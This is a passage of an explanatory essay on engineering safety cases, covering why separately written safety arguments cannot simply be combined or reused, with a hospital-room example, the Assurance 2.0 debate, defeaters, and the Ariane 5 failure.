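# Why safety arguments cannot simply be combined or reused

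## What a safety case is, and what combining two of them means

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds or operates the system usually writes it, and a regulator or an independent assessor reads it before the system goes into service. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry and spread to oil platforms, railways, defence and cars. Researchers now propose them for AI models too.

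A full safety case takes a lot of work, so engineers would like to assemble one from existing arguments, or keep an old one when the system is moved or updated. This is riskier than it looks because every argument relies on assumptions. Combining it with another argument, moving the system to a new building or releasing new software can make those assumptions false, even if each argument was good on its own.

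### The parts of a safety case

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through a simplified safety case for a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. A claim is a statement that the argument sets out to support, and the top claim here is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Hawkins then defines its terms. "The pump" is the device in a particular design document, as the factory ships it to wholesalers. "Routine use" is use according to the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. Three smaller claims support the top claim, one for each hazard in the hazard log: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection.

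Suppose now that the pump has an alarm, which Hawkins's example does not include. If the tube blocks, insulin stops flowing and the patient's blood sugar rises, so the claim about high blood sugar depends partly on a nurse hearing the alarm. That fragment of the case might look like this:

| Part | Meaning | In the alarm example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that the argument sets out to support | A nurse will hear the alarm and reach the patient before harm occurs |
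| Evidence | Test results, analyses, records | Sound measurements three metres from the pump; timed trials with nurses |
| Argument | The reasoning from evidence to claim | The alarm is clearly louder than a ward, and nurses who heard it came in time |
| Context | The stated system, setting and use within which the claim should hold | This model of pump, on a general ward, with the volume at the factory setting |
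| Assumption | A statement that the argument relies on without proving it | No other device in the room drowns out the alarm |

Even a good safety argument does not prove its claim. Hawkins describes such arguments as mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim likely but not certain. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible because later information can overturn the claim.

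### Origins and notations

British nuclear engineers were writing safety cases for reactor designs by the end of the 1950s, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces their wider use to a government committee under Lord Robens, which argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167, and the inquiry that followed recommended safety cases for the offshore industry.

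Early safety cases were narratives, and the argument was often missing or hard to find. In the late 1970s, according to Rushby, Britain was considering an American reactor design in which computers carried out more of the functions, including emergency shutdown. The engineers on the British safety case had no good way to fit computers into it, so they required an explicit argument for why the evidence was enough. But the arguments were still written in prose and hard to follow. As late as 1995, three researchers at York reported that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases before they could extract the argument.

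Diagrams were the remedy, and two notations became common. Researchers at the University of York created the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. It shows claims as rectangles, the reasoning between them as parallelograms and references to evidence as circles, with context and assumptions attached at the side by a different kind of arrow. Its reference text is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body for safety engineers. SCSC adds that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

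The other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), comes from the British firm Adelard. Rushby finds the two notations similar apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows. The larger difference, in his view, is that CAE users focus more on explaining in words why each step holds, while GSN users focus more on the overall structure. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) says that GSN breaks the argument down more finely and supports modules and reusable patterns.

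Engineers now use the same form of argument for security and reliability, and the general name for it is "assurance case". Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, list the industries whose standards or regulations require one: cars, rail signalling, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) adds DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software, to the standards that promote assurance cases. But as Rushby points out, DO-178C mentions an assurance case only as one way to justify an alternative to the usual methods. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates, so people working on AI wanted to reuse safety arguments almost as soon as they began making them.

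### Whether safety cases work

Regulators rely heavily on safety cases, but the evidence for their effectiveness is thin. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for research on whether money spent on a safety case improves safety more than the same money spent on other safety work, and found very little. All three work at York, where much of the method originated, so the criticism comes from inside the field. The main study they found drew on a literature review and on interviews in which practitioners reported on their own work. They considered accounts of large projects that had used safety cases to be little more than detailed anecdotes. They conclude that nobody has shown how safety cases compare with alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards, not that safety cases are worthless.

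The gap is understandable because companies keep their safety cases confidential, and no manager will pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers can compare the results. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) adds that industries adopt safety cases where accidents are severe but rare, which leaves too few accidents for statistical analysis. Habli and his co-authors sketch a study that would compare a GSN safety case, a hazard log and standard DO-178C paperwork by the number of software-related safety events over five years of operation, but they doubt that industry would fund it.

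The remaining evidence on whether safety cases improve safety is suggestive. According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change to safety cases. But there was no comparison group, and the Piper Alpha disaster gave the industry plenty of other reasons to change. Hawkins recounts the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. That conclusion is one investigator's judgement about what would have happened, but the errors do show that a safety case can be almost useless.

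*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, though it concedes that empirical evidence is lacking. Participants in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) valued them for communication between disciplines but complained of poor tools, weak integration with the rest of their work and a shortage of experienced people.

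A later evaluation went beyond collecting opinions. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) wrote an assurance case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, from damage by its own beams. They worked from public documents and recorded every reason for doubt as a defeater, which is a fact or doubt that removes the support for a claim unless it is rebutted. The finished case had 506 elements and took about 92 working days. The public documents did not cover ten of its 105 defeaters in detail. Three senior CERN experts reviewed the case. They rejected none of the 102 defeaters that the team had rated as relevant, and their corrections added six more.

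This is evidence that writing the argument down reveals doubts, but it is less clear how much it shows about the value of doing so. The team studied one machine that was already running, and three of the four developers work for a company that specialises in assurance cases. CERN's engineers may already know what is missing from the public documents. The experts also started from the team's list instead of drawing up their own, which probably makes the list look more complete than it was. And the study compared the cost of the case with the cost of building the protection system (about 200 million dollars), whereas Habli and his co-authors asked for a comparison with another safety method.

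### Three ways to combine or reuse an argument

People who talk of combining or reusing safety arguments may mean any of three operations, and the alarm example can show all of them.

The first is joining arguments about parts into an argument about the whole. A hospital room holds the insulin pump, a ventilator and a heart monitor. Each manufacturer has an argument that a nurse will hear its device's alarm, and the hospital would like to conclude that nurses will hear every alarm in the room. The devices and arguments are unchanged, but each device is now part of the setting of the other two, and the pump's argument depends on the assumption that no other device will drown out its alarm.

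People can also reuse an argument in a new setting. The manufacturer starts to sell the same pump for use at home, where there is no nurse and the only other person is asleep two rooms away. The sound measurements are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim that someone will come in time.

The last operation is reuse after a design change. The pump stays on the ward but gets a new sealed casing that is easier to clean but also muffles the speaker. The manufacturer would like to examine only the casing and keep everything else, including the hazard analysis, the trials with nurses, and most of the argument. Engineers call this incremental safety assurance. They call the things they carry over safety artifacts, which range from single test results to whole safety cases. Hawkins lists problems with the last two operations among the possible challenges to his pump case. Someone might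 modify the pump so that it no longer matches the design document, or a hospital might use it in a way the user's guide did not foresee. Either change would make the context stated in the safety case false, even though the evidence would stay the same.

Industry has strong reasons to want all three. The most obvious is the amount of work a safety case takes. The 92 days at CERN produced what the company's engineers regard as a medium-sized case, for a system that other people had already designed and documented. A second reason is that the work is divided. A car maker buys many of its components from other firms, each of which knows its own component well, sells it to several customers and may not want to reveal how it works. Even inside one company, Rushby notes, a large case is too much for one person, so people working on one part have to be able to ignore the internal details of another.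 Dividing a case into modules, with contracts between them, is one response. The third reason is frequent updates, especially to software, since releases would be rare if each one needed a fresh safety case. Yet *ACCESS* (2024) reports that a change to a design document or an analysis can invalidate the case that cites it, and that engineers still trace such effects mostly by hand.

### Why safety belongs to the system in its setting

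Engineers call safety an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system in its setting and arises from how the parts interact. No part has it by itself. This makes safety different from a property like weight, where the total for a hospital trolley carrying three devices is just the sum of the separate weights. The loudness of an alarm is a property of the pump, but whether a nurse hears it also depends on the walls, the other machines and how many nurses are on shift. A supplier can deliver a reliable pump with a loud alarm, but the pump is safe only if certain things are true of the place where it is used.

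A safety case deals with this by stating those things as context and assumptions. In GSN, a context or assumption attached to a claim applies to everything beneath that claim, and SCSC tells authors that they need not repeat it lower down. This keeps diagrams readable, but an engineer who reuses a lower branch elsewhere can easily leave behind the conditions attached to the claims above it.

The CERN case shows such dependencies in a real system. Each of the four developers took one subsystem. One branch claimed that the equipment for disposing of the beam would safely absorb stray particles, and there was good evidence that the absorbers could take the heat of a beam of normal density. But the disposal equipment does not control the beam's density, so that part of the argument had to come from another developer's branch, about the monitors that track the beam around the ring. Viger and colleagues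 found six such links between branches, each beneath a defeater that someone had written down. They found them by asking, when one branch could not resolve a doubt alone, whether another subsystem dealt with it. They did this in regular joint reviews, which the makers of a pump and a ventilator do not normally hold.

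## The argument that safety arguments do not compose

*Is Current Incremental Safety Assurance Sound?* (2015), by Cassano, Grigorova and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada, criticises incremental safety assurance, which copies the way engineers improve products in small steps. The paper gives two reasons. The first is that safety arguments are not compositional, meaning that conclusions which hold separately may not hold together. The second is that a change to one part of a design can affect the safety of the whole.

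### Why proofs can be joined

An argument uses rules of inference to get from premises to a conclusion. In classical logic, the logic of ordinary mathematics, these rules have no exceptions. If every pump on a ward has an alarm, and the device by bed four is a pump on that ward, then that device has an alarm. Someone may later discover that a premise was false, perhaps because a technician removed a speaker, but the conclusion still follows from the premises.

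Deductive reasoning is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Write P ⊢ C for "conclusion C follows from the premises P", and P ∪ Q for the premises of P and Q together. If P ⊢ C, then P ∪ Q ⊢ C, whatever Q contains. So if P₁ ⊢ C₁ and P₂ ⊢ C₂, both conclusions follow from the combined premises P₁ ∪ P₂. Mathematicians rely on this whenever they cite a theorem without proving it again.

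According to Cassano and colleagues, safety arguments are not monotonic because their inferences are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them. Adding P₂ may therefore overturn C₁, adding P₁ may overturn C₂, and in some cases both happen.

Cassano and colleagues model such an inference using a scheme that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in the 1950s. In Toulmin's best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably Harry is a British subject, unless both his parents were foreigners. Harry's birthplace is the data. The general rule that people born in Bermuda are British subjects is the warrant, which justifies the step from the data to the conclusion. The word "presumably" shows that the step is not certain, and the part after "unless" is the rebuttal, a circumstance in which the warrant does not apply. If the rebuttal holds, Harry was still born in Bermuda,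 but his birthplace may not settle whether he is a British subject.

### Two arguments about one hospital room

An invented example shows how the conclusions of two safety arguments can both fail. A patient with an airborne infection is in a single room on a hospital ward, connected to an insulin pump. The pump's manufacturer and the hospital's infection team each write a safety argument about the room.

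The manufacturer argues that a nurse will notice a stopped infusion within one minute unless the door is closed. It reasons that the alarm sounds when the infusion stops, and that nurses enter the room every ten minutes, so one is always nearby.

The infection team argues that because staff keep the door closed, airborne infection stays in the room unless people open the door often.

Logicians can write both as default rules. A default rule has a condition, then a colon, then something that must be consistent with everything known, then a slash and the conclusion. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not":

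- Alarm argument: A ∧ V : ¬D / N
- Infection argument: D : ¬O / I

A means that the alarm sounds when the infusion stops, V that nurses visit every ten minutes, D that staff keep the door closed, and O that people open the door often. The conclusions are N, that a nurse notices within a minute, and I, that the infection stays in the room. The alarm rule is to conclude N if A and V are known and nothing known implies that the door is closed.

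The argument requires one more fact, which is so ordinary that neither team would think to write it down. A nurse who enters every ten minutes opens the door often, at least six times an hour (V → O).

| Premises | Will a nurse notice within a minute (N)? | Will the infection stay in the room (I)? |
|---|---|---|
| A and V | Yes, since nothing implies a closed door | No argument either way |
| D | No argument either way | Yes, since nothing implies frequent opening |
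| A, V and D | No longer follows, because the door is closed | No longer follows, because the visits open the door often |

Each argument holds given its own premises, but each contains the fact that defeats the other. The premises can still all be true together, because a door can stay closed between visits and open six times an hour. Since neither team has made a false statement, a reviewer who read the two arguments on different days could reasonably approve both.

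When a safety argument no longer works, its conclusion may still be true. A nurse might hear the alarm through the door, and the room's ventilation might contain the infection, but the hospital no longer has an argument for either claim.

One argument has an exception for a closed door and the other states that the door is closed, so a search for the word "door" would find that conflict. The conflict over the visits is harder to find because "nurses enter every ten minutes" does not mention a door, and the reviewer has to infer that the nurses come in through one.

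Cassano and colleagues call the joining of safety arguments "clearly unsound". This is right in the logician's sense, in which a rule of inference is unsound if it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion even once. But it does not mean that joining usually fails. For example, the hospital could add an argument that the floor is dry without affecting either conclusion about the patient. The logic shows only that someone has to check. The paper does not establish how often the check would find a problem, which is an empirical question. It gives two real cases, a car's ignition switch and an all-metal hip implant, and leaves controlled experiments to future work.

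### Three kinds of defeater

A closed door is one kind of defeater, and the kind matters because it affects where a reviewer should look. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two: a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives doubts about the evidence a category of their own:

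| Kind | What it attacks | Example from the alarm argument |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The ward's log shows that an infusion stopped and no nurse came for four minutes |
| Undermining | The evidence | The sound meter was out of calibration |
| Undercutting | The inference | The measurements are right, but somebody took them with the door open, and it is now closed |

Most of Toulmin's "rebuttals" are undercutting defeaters in this scheme, so the names can be confusing. The fact that Harry's parents are foreign removes the reason for thinking that he is British, but does not directly show that he isn't.

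Both defeaters in the hospital room are undercutting, and I expect this to be common when people combine arguments. The evidence for each argument is still good. If the manufacturer measured the alarm again under the original conditions, it would get the same result and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

### A local change with effects elsewhere

Cassano and colleagues' other objection concerns how engineers divide a general safety claim into specific ones. The hospital might divide "this room is adequately safe" into a claim about the alarm, another about infection and several more. Such a division is sound only if the engineers know how the parts interact and how those interactions can fail.

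Cassano and colleagues call it a serious misconception to treat this division as a list of replaceable parts, in which an engineer can swap in a new part that satisfies the same specific claim as the old one and keep everything else. The specific claims came from a view of the whole design that included the old part.

Suppose the hospital dealt with the closed-door problem by confirming that nurses could hear the alarm through the thin door. The hospital then installs a heavier door with better seals. The new door passes every test for doors and contains infection better than the old one, but it also blocks the sound of the alarm. An engineer who examined only the door and the claim about it would record an improvement and miss that a claim about the pump no longer holds, even though nobody changed the pump.

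Cassano and colleagues want engineers to reassess both the parts involved in the division and the whole design, because unexpected interactions can create new hazards. They add that when one safety goal is divided into two, one of the new goals may undermine the other. Formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check designs, normally rely on monotonic logic when refining a goal this way, which leaves little room to revise an earlier step.

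The paper argues that starting again after every change would be unaffordable in industries such as cars and medical devices. It proposes keeping an explicit safety case and using it to trace what each change affects. A change may affect only a few arguments, but these are not necessarily the ones about the part that changed. The paper also calls for "rely/guarantee" principles, under which each safety artifact would state what must be true for its guarantee to hold.

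They concede that incremental work often seems to go smoothly when experienced engineers pay enough attention to side effects. But they object that outsiders cannot check this, because the knowledge exists only in the engineers' heads.

### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of SRI, a research institute in California, propose a different approach, Assurance 2.0, in a 2020 manifesto of the same name. They accept that people can always raise doubts about a safety case, but they would rather repair the argument until its steps have no exceptions than use a logic that allows them.

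Rushby had already criticised Toulmin's influence on safety cases in 2015. In classical logic, anyone who accepts the premises and the rules has to accept the conclusion, whatever the argument is about. Toulmin was interested in fields like ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree even on the premises, and his method does not separate reasoning from subject matter in this way. Rushby thought safety engineers should keep the two separate. He still described safety arguments as inductive then, and he saw no satisfactory, generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments.

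The later *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) is stricter. It requires every reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. If the smaller claims only "strongly suggest" the larger one, either the step is a fallacy or a claim is missing. The premises need only be reasonable, since nobody can prove facts about a hospital the way they would prove a theorem. The paper calls this approach Natural Language Deductivism, a name critics coined as an insult.

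Much of the argument depends on the side-claim, an extra claim that makes a step deductive. If engineers divide a safety claim by hazard, the side-claim must establish that they have found all the hazards and considered them singly and in combination. If they divide it by component, the side-claim may have to establish that the property in question carries over from the components to the whole.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, discuss a system with two redundant subsystems, A and B, either of which is enough for safety. They require the argument to show that the system is safe when only A works, when only B works, and when both work. The third claim is needed because A and B might interfere with each other.

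They require the finished argument to be indefeasible. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes the term from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Complete knowledge that a system is safe would require omniscience. People can at most have a well-justified belief, with every doubt examined so thoroughly that they do not expect any credible new information to change the decision.

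Anyone can attach a defeater, or doubt, to any part of the case, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The engineers then investigate. If the doubt is correct, they change the argument and possibly the system, and if it is mistaken, they record why. They may also accept it as a residual doubt if they can justify treating the risk as insignificant. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to AI, so a case is incomplete and does not support its top claim until the developers have dismissed or accepted every defeater.

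This explains why Bloomfield and colleagues set aside the logics that Cassano's group appeals to. Those logics are used to work out what can be concluded while exceptions apply or premises contradict each other. In Assurance 2.0, nobody should draw conclusions from a case in that state. Defeaters are meant to be temporary, and the software only has to show which claims are still open to question.

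The two approaches also place the burden of proof differently. Under the default rule, the claim about the alarm stands until someone shows that the door is closed. Bloomfield and colleagues translate their arguments into a logic programming language, where a claim with a defeater attached holds only if someone shows that the defeater is false. Once a reviewer writes "the door may be closed", the claim is unsupported until someone shows that the door is open. This is safer, but only for doubts that somebody has recorded, because a claim with no defeater attached has nothing extra to satisfy.

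### The problem returns in the premises

To see what the deductive approach changes, take the hospital room again and turn each exception into a premise. The manufacturer now has to state that the door is open, and the infection team has to state that people seldom open it:

- Alarm argument: A ∧ V ∧ ¬D → N
- Infection argument: D ∧ ¬O → I

Neither step now has exceptions, at least none from this example, so by monotonicity, joining the arguments cannot remove either conclusion. But the combined premises contradict each other in two places. The alarm argument requires the door to be open, while the infection argument requires it to be closed. The visits also imply that the door is opened often, which contradicts the infection argument.

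In classical logic, contradictory premises entail anything. "The door is closed" entails "the door is closed or the patient is at home", because an "or" statement is true whenever one side is true. Adding the premise "the door is not closed" rules out the first side, so the patient must be at home. The same two steps prove that a nurse will notice the stopped infusion, and that no nurse will. Both original conclusions still follow from the combined premises, but they are worthless because their negations follow too.

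A reviewer with both arguments on one page would probably see the contradiction. In practice, the arguments may be in separate documents from separate organisations, and nobody writes out the combined list of premises. Instead, people find a false premise. If the door in the real room is closed, the alarm argument is valid (its conclusion follows from its premises) but not sound (one of the premises is false). The infection argument is also unsound, because nurses often open the door when they visit.

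Bloomfield and colleagues point out that when one of the smaller claims in a step is false, the larger claim may still be true. To conclude that it is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Their method instead marks the larger claim as "unsupported", a third value besides true and false. The default rules gave the same result. The hospital has lost its reasons for believing N and I, but it has not gained a proof that either is false.

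### What the two diagnoses agree on

When Cassano and colleagues deny that safety arguments are compositional, they mean arguments that people wrote separately and then put together. Bloomfield and colleagues do say that once every step in a case passes scrutiny, support for the top claim follows "by compositionality", but they mean the steps of a single case, with side-claims that cover interactions between the parts. Nobody has written a side-claim that neither the alarm argument nor the infection argument undermines the other, and in this room it would be false.

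Both diagnoses require the same check in practice. Before relying on two arguments together, someone has to take everything that one argument depends on and check whether the other argument, or anything known about the setting, makes it false. This takes two comparisons for two arguments, one in each direction, and 380 for 20 arguments, not counting checks for problems that appear only when three or more arguments are combined. The number of comparisons is a good reason to write assumptions down in a form that other people can search.

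The repair would also be the same whether the original fault lay in the inferences or in the premises, so an engineer could find it without deciding which. The hospital could send the pump's alarm to the nurses' phones, so that the claim about the alarm no longer depends on an open door. It could also replace most of the visits with a camera, so that the door stays closed for longer.

I think the deductive form has one practical advantage. The manufacturer must state and justify the premise "the door is open", so the infection team can find it and object. A defeasible argument can include the same information in its "unless" clause, but it can still look complete if the manufacturer leaves that clause out.

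Neither form helps with an exception that nobody has thought of. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a judgement of indefeasibility may rest on a hazard analysis, and that nobody can declare a hazard analysis perfect. Combining arguments makes this worse, because the other argument is new information. The manufacturer may have been right to think that nothing credible could change its conclusion about an ordinary room with an open door, but that judgement does not carry over to an isolation room.

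This matters for Assurance 2.0 because it depends heavily on reuse. Bloomfield and Rushby expect engineers to assemble large parts of a case from "theories", standard arguments written and ideally certified in advance. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes them as reusable templates. The remaining parts include "glue logic" to hold the rest together, and I expect many of the problems in this section to end up there. Certifying a theory in advance cannot settle whether its side-claims are true in a setting its authors never saw.

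Bloomfield and colleagues also offer a way to quantify doubt about the combined claim. By default, they measure doubt as one minus confidence and add the doubts about the smaller claims and the side-claim. Suppose the hospital has 2% doubt about the alarm, 3% about infection, and 10% about whether the two arguments interfere with each other. Its doubt about the combined claim is 15%. If it forgets the side-claim, it gets 5% and believes that this estimate is cautious.

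Combining arguments can also make the reasoning circular. Rushby considered a rule under which readers would interpret each smaller claim assuming that all the others in the same step are true, but rejected it for this reason. For example, a sprinkler argument might assume that the fire alarm works, while the alarm argument assumes that the sprinklers protect the alarm's cables. Each argument holds if the other does, but one fire could disable both systems. As a compromise, Rushby let each claim rely only on claims that come earlier in the step. He also complained that the common notations did not define context and assumptions precisely, and that no tool checked whether the people who used a claim understood it as its writers did.

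### Arguing by elimination

If hidden defeaters are the main danger, one response is eliminative argumentation, which builds the whole argument around looking for them. Engineers list every reason they can find why a system might be unsafe and try to refute each one, instead of collecting reasons to believe that it is safe. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that a theory gains support as people eliminate the reasons why it might be false. Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein adapted it for assurance cases.

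An eliminative argument has claims, evidence, inference rules, defeaters and terminators, which mark where a line of doubt ends. For example, the terminator "Is OK" means that an inference rule has no undercutting defeaters because its premises are equivalent to its conclusion. The engineers challenge the evidence and the inferences as well as the top claim, so they have a reason to ask about the closed door even when every measurement is accurate. The CERN team, with its 105 defeaters, worked in much the same way.

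Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the method with a newly installed electric light. An electrician refutes the doubt that the light is faulty by showing that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine. In a longer version of the example, someone objects that the light may work now and fail next week. The list of checks is complete if "fine" means that the light works now, but not if it also means that the light will keep working.

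The method's weakness is that eliminating every reason on a list establishes safety only if the list is complete. Bloomfield and colleagues warn about a related error, reversing a positive argument. Suppose such an argument shows that the light is fine if the bulb, switch and wiring are fine. It does not follow in general that the light is faulty if any one of them is faulty. The reversal is valid only if the light is fine exactly when all three are.

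Goodenough and his colleagues also proposed a way to express confidence in such an argument. Diemert and colleagues explain that it takes the form x|y, where y is the number of defeaters identified and x is the number resolved. It is read as "x out of y" and is not a fraction or a probability.

One advantage of this notation for combined arguments is that a new defeater lowers confidence even when the old evidence has not changed. Suppose the manufacturer has identified three defeaters for the alarm argument and resolved them all, for a score of 3|3. The pump then moves to the isolation room, someone adds the closed door as a fourth defeater, and the score becomes 3|4. But the method does not define how much confidence falls, and it counts a trivial doubt and a fatal one equally. A team that searches less thoroughly will also find fewer defeaters and reach a perfect score more easily.

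### A taxonomy of defeaters

Since an incomplete list is the main weakness, researchers have tried to make the search more systematic. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues at Iowa State University wanted to find out what kinds of defeater people had recorded. They searched three databases for papers from 2004 to 2024 and followed citations to find more. They left out the many papers that contained part of an assurance case but no defeaters. After adding arguments from their own work on small drones, they had six safety arguments from ten papers.

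Two of the authors read this material independently and gave every new defeater a label. They then compared labels, merged those that overlapped and grouped the rest into seven categories. The examples here are all about drones:

| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The reasoning is faulty | The battery is new, so the flight will succeed |
| Contextual | Conditions in use differ from those assumed | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected |
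| Evidence validity | The evidence is incomplete or unreliable | Tests of the maximum wind speed left out turbulence |
| Requirements | A safety requirement is missing, wrong, unclear, outdated or inconsistent | Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the radio |
| Structural | The design lacks redundancy or has harmful dependencies | One electrical fault in the ground station disables several systems |
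| Adversarial | Someone causes harm on purpose | An attacker jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Knowledge is incomplete or the world is random | Random turbulence stops the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

For the logical fallacies, the team adopted William Greenwell and colleagues' classification of 18 types. One is the fallacy of composition, or assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

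The taxonomy has no category for a defeater that comes from another argument. The closed door would probably count as contextual, a shared power supply would be structural, and conflicting specifications would come under requirements. This is reasonable, because the categories describe what is wrong and not where the information came from. But a reviewer could go through all seven categories for the alarm argument without having a reason to open the infection team's document. For combined arguments, I would add a question about what assumptions the other arguments about this system depend on.

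Gohar and colleagues based their general taxonomy on only six arguments, some of them their own. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that the categories overlap, and they warn that fixed categories might discourage people from thinking of new defeaters. They had not yet tested whether reviewers who use the taxonomy find more defeaters than those who don't.

### Defeater Cards

Anyone who reuses a safety argument needs to know about the defeaters already found for it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record for each defeater. They reviewed 46 papers, some from neighbouring fields such as AI model documentation, and drew up 16 criteria for good documentation. The resulting card has basic data, such as a version number and a status, followed by six headings: what, why, who, when, where and how.

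Several of the card's fields would help with reuse. The card lists every claim the defeater affects, since one defeater can trigger others elsewhere in the argument. The card also records the assumptions behind the doubt, the events that could bring it about, and any risk that remains after mitigation. A card for the alarm argument could name "the hospital uses this room for an infectious patient" as a trigger. A nurse manager could act on that without understanding the rest of the safety case.

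In one of the two worked examples, the failure comes from combining sensors. A drone detects other aircraft by combining radio position reports, radar and a camera. The safety argument assumed that several sensors would make detection more reliable, since one could make up for another. But when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining their data can amplify their shared errors, and the drone then switches between avoiding an object and ignoring it. According to the card, this happened in 15% of 100 test missions.

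The same card shows that a complete form can still contain a weak answer. Its main mitigation is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That should help with glare, but the card also lists partly hidden objects and radar clutter as causes, and changing the camera's angle to the sun would not fix those. The card does state that some risk of missing an aircraft remains, and a reviewer can see the gap because the problem and the remedy are on one page.

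The other worked example concerns circuits made of DNA, and twelve more published cards cover seven systems. There has not yet been a study with outside users. The paper also warns of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones so that its case looks thoroughly tested. It suggests countering this with formal criteria for completeness, automatic searches of logs and past failures, and assessment by third parties.

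## Ariane 5's first flight: a proven component in a new rocket

The first flight of Ariane 5 is a real example, unlike the hospital room. A component with a good record on one rocket destroyed another rocket because two arguments about the component no longer held.

The European rocket Ariane 5 took off uncrewed from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. Le Lann (1996), *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, estimated that the accident cost about 370 million dollars and caused a year's delay. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, set up a board of inquiry under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which published its report, Lions (1996), *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, six weeks after the accident.

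### The component and its spare function

The main computer steered the rocket by swivelling the nozzles of the engine and the two boosters. It relied on the inertial reference system for the rocket's direction and motion at every moment. This system contained laser gyroscopes, which sense rotation, and accelerometers, which sense changes in speed, and its own computer turned their readings into angles and velocities. The rocket carried two of these systems, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch to it immediately if the first failed.

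Before launch, each unit has to measure which way is down and which way is north. This process, called alignment, takes at least 45 minutes and only works while the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, the units went into flight mode nine seconds before ignition. If the countdown stopped just after that, a new alignment could use up a short launch window. The engineers therefore let the alignment software run for 50 seconds after flight mode began, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. This feature was useful once, in 1989.

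Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. Flight mode began three seconds before ignition and lift-off came about seven seconds after ignition, so the software kept running for about 40 seconds of flight and produced meaningless results. The project kept the feature so that the two rockets would have the same system. The board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. That view is often sensible, because any change can introduce new errors.

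### The two arguments

The designers had set a maximum workload target of 80% for the unit's computer, and every check in the software takes processing time. They analysed each operation that could raise an exception, which is a signal that the computer cannot carry out an instruction normally. Seven variables could cause an exception when the software converted them from one number format to another. The designers protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, a measure of alignment precision that depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity.

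Lions gives the reasons for this choice, and for what a unit did after an exception. Set out in steps, the first argument is about overflow, which happens when a number is too large for its format:

1. While the alignment software is running, the rocket's horizontal velocity stays low.
2. So the horizontal bias stays well below the largest number that the new format can hold.
3. So the conversion cannot overflow, and a check would waste processing time.

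The second argument is about shutting down:

1. An exception means that a random hardware fault has occurred in that unit.
2. Random faults seldom strike both units in one flight.
3. So a unit that detects an exception should report it and shut down, and the backup will take over.

The conclusion of the overflow argument was true for Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the horizontal bias well within the limit. It is less certain that anyone had properly shown this. The board found no evidence that the designers had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables, and it concluded that nobody had fully understood what values the horizontal bias might take after lift-off. Ariane 4's successful flights could not settle the question, because the rocket would have flown the same way whether the designers had analysed those values carefully or guessed correctly.

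The shutdown argument rests on a familiar calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a random fault during a flight. If the faults are independent, the chance that both units fail is one in a million. Now suppose that the shared software also contains a design error that is triggered on one flight in ten thousand. Both units fail together when this happens, so the chance of losing both is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original estimate. Adding a third identical unit would make almost no difference.

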